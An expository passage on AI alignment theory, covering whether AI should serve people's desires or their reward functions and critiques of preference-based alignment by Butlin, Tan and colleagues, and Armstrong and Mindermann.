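People may also change their answers because they know a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. Such answers show how people want a machine to behave, which may be more useful to its designers than how they would behave themselves.

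### What should AI aim at?

Even a perfect model of people's choices wouldn't settle what an AI system should do with it. The philosopher Patrick Butlin asked in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) whether AI should promote what people desire or what their brains' reward functions reward. He found some reason to think promoting the latter would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because psychologists don't yet agree on how human reward works.

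Whether a system should serve a person's desires or their reward function seems to depend on the case. Homer wanted a chocolate bar that he turned out not to like, so a system that served his desire would have disappointed him. The reward function seems the better target in such cases because it doesn't depend on false expectations. But people who take naltrexone to escape an addiction want to change what their brains reward, and a system that served their reward functions would work against them. Such a system could also favour the experience machine, which many people would refuse. Desires seem the better target when people understand what they want and would still want it on reflection.

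Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong basis for alignment. They criticise three views that they call *preferentist*: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that AI should satisfy its user's preferences or, for a group, their combined preferences.

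One argument against representing preferences as a ranking is that people construct them from reasons and values, which the ranking leaves out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she chose them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. A defender of preferences can reply that Alice's deeper preference is for health, and that the assistant only has to look beyond her choice of food. That reply is fair in this case, but it works less well for values such as kindness, where people may have no settled ranking until they think about what kindness requires in a new situation.

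Tan and colleagues also argue that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A person who enjoys humiliating others can satisfy every axiom, so a system that only maximises the satisfaction of preferences has no reason to refuse to help them. Tan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that are negotiated by the people affected and suited to the systems' social roles, such as the standards of a good assistant.

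They also cite decades of research in which people choose inconsistently, misjudge probabilities and respond to the wording of a question. The reply from Pitis and from Bowling and colleagues applies here too: people may have coherent goals but pursue them badly.

That reply protects the reward hypothesis, but it makes a reward much harder to infer. If people's choices can depart from their goals, we can infer the goals from the choices only if we know what errors people make. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that illustrates this problem. When 75 of 100 people choose A over B, the data fit equally well whether people value A more and usually choose well or value B more and usually choose badly. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule out the second interpretation. That requires other evidence, such as whether people regret their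 choices or change them when someone explains the options.

The reply also doesn't address the part of the case that doesn't rely on error. Tan and colleagues argue that rational people need not satisfy the axioms, for instance because they can't rank some of their values against each other, like the job seeker choosing between Lisbon and Oslo.

Developers could still use reward models without basing them on preferences. They could ask people which of two replies better meets the standard for a good medical assistant, instead of which they prefer, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the answers. People with opposite tastes might give the same answer. But they would first have to agree on the standard, and a model trained on their judgements could still reward a means as if it were an end.
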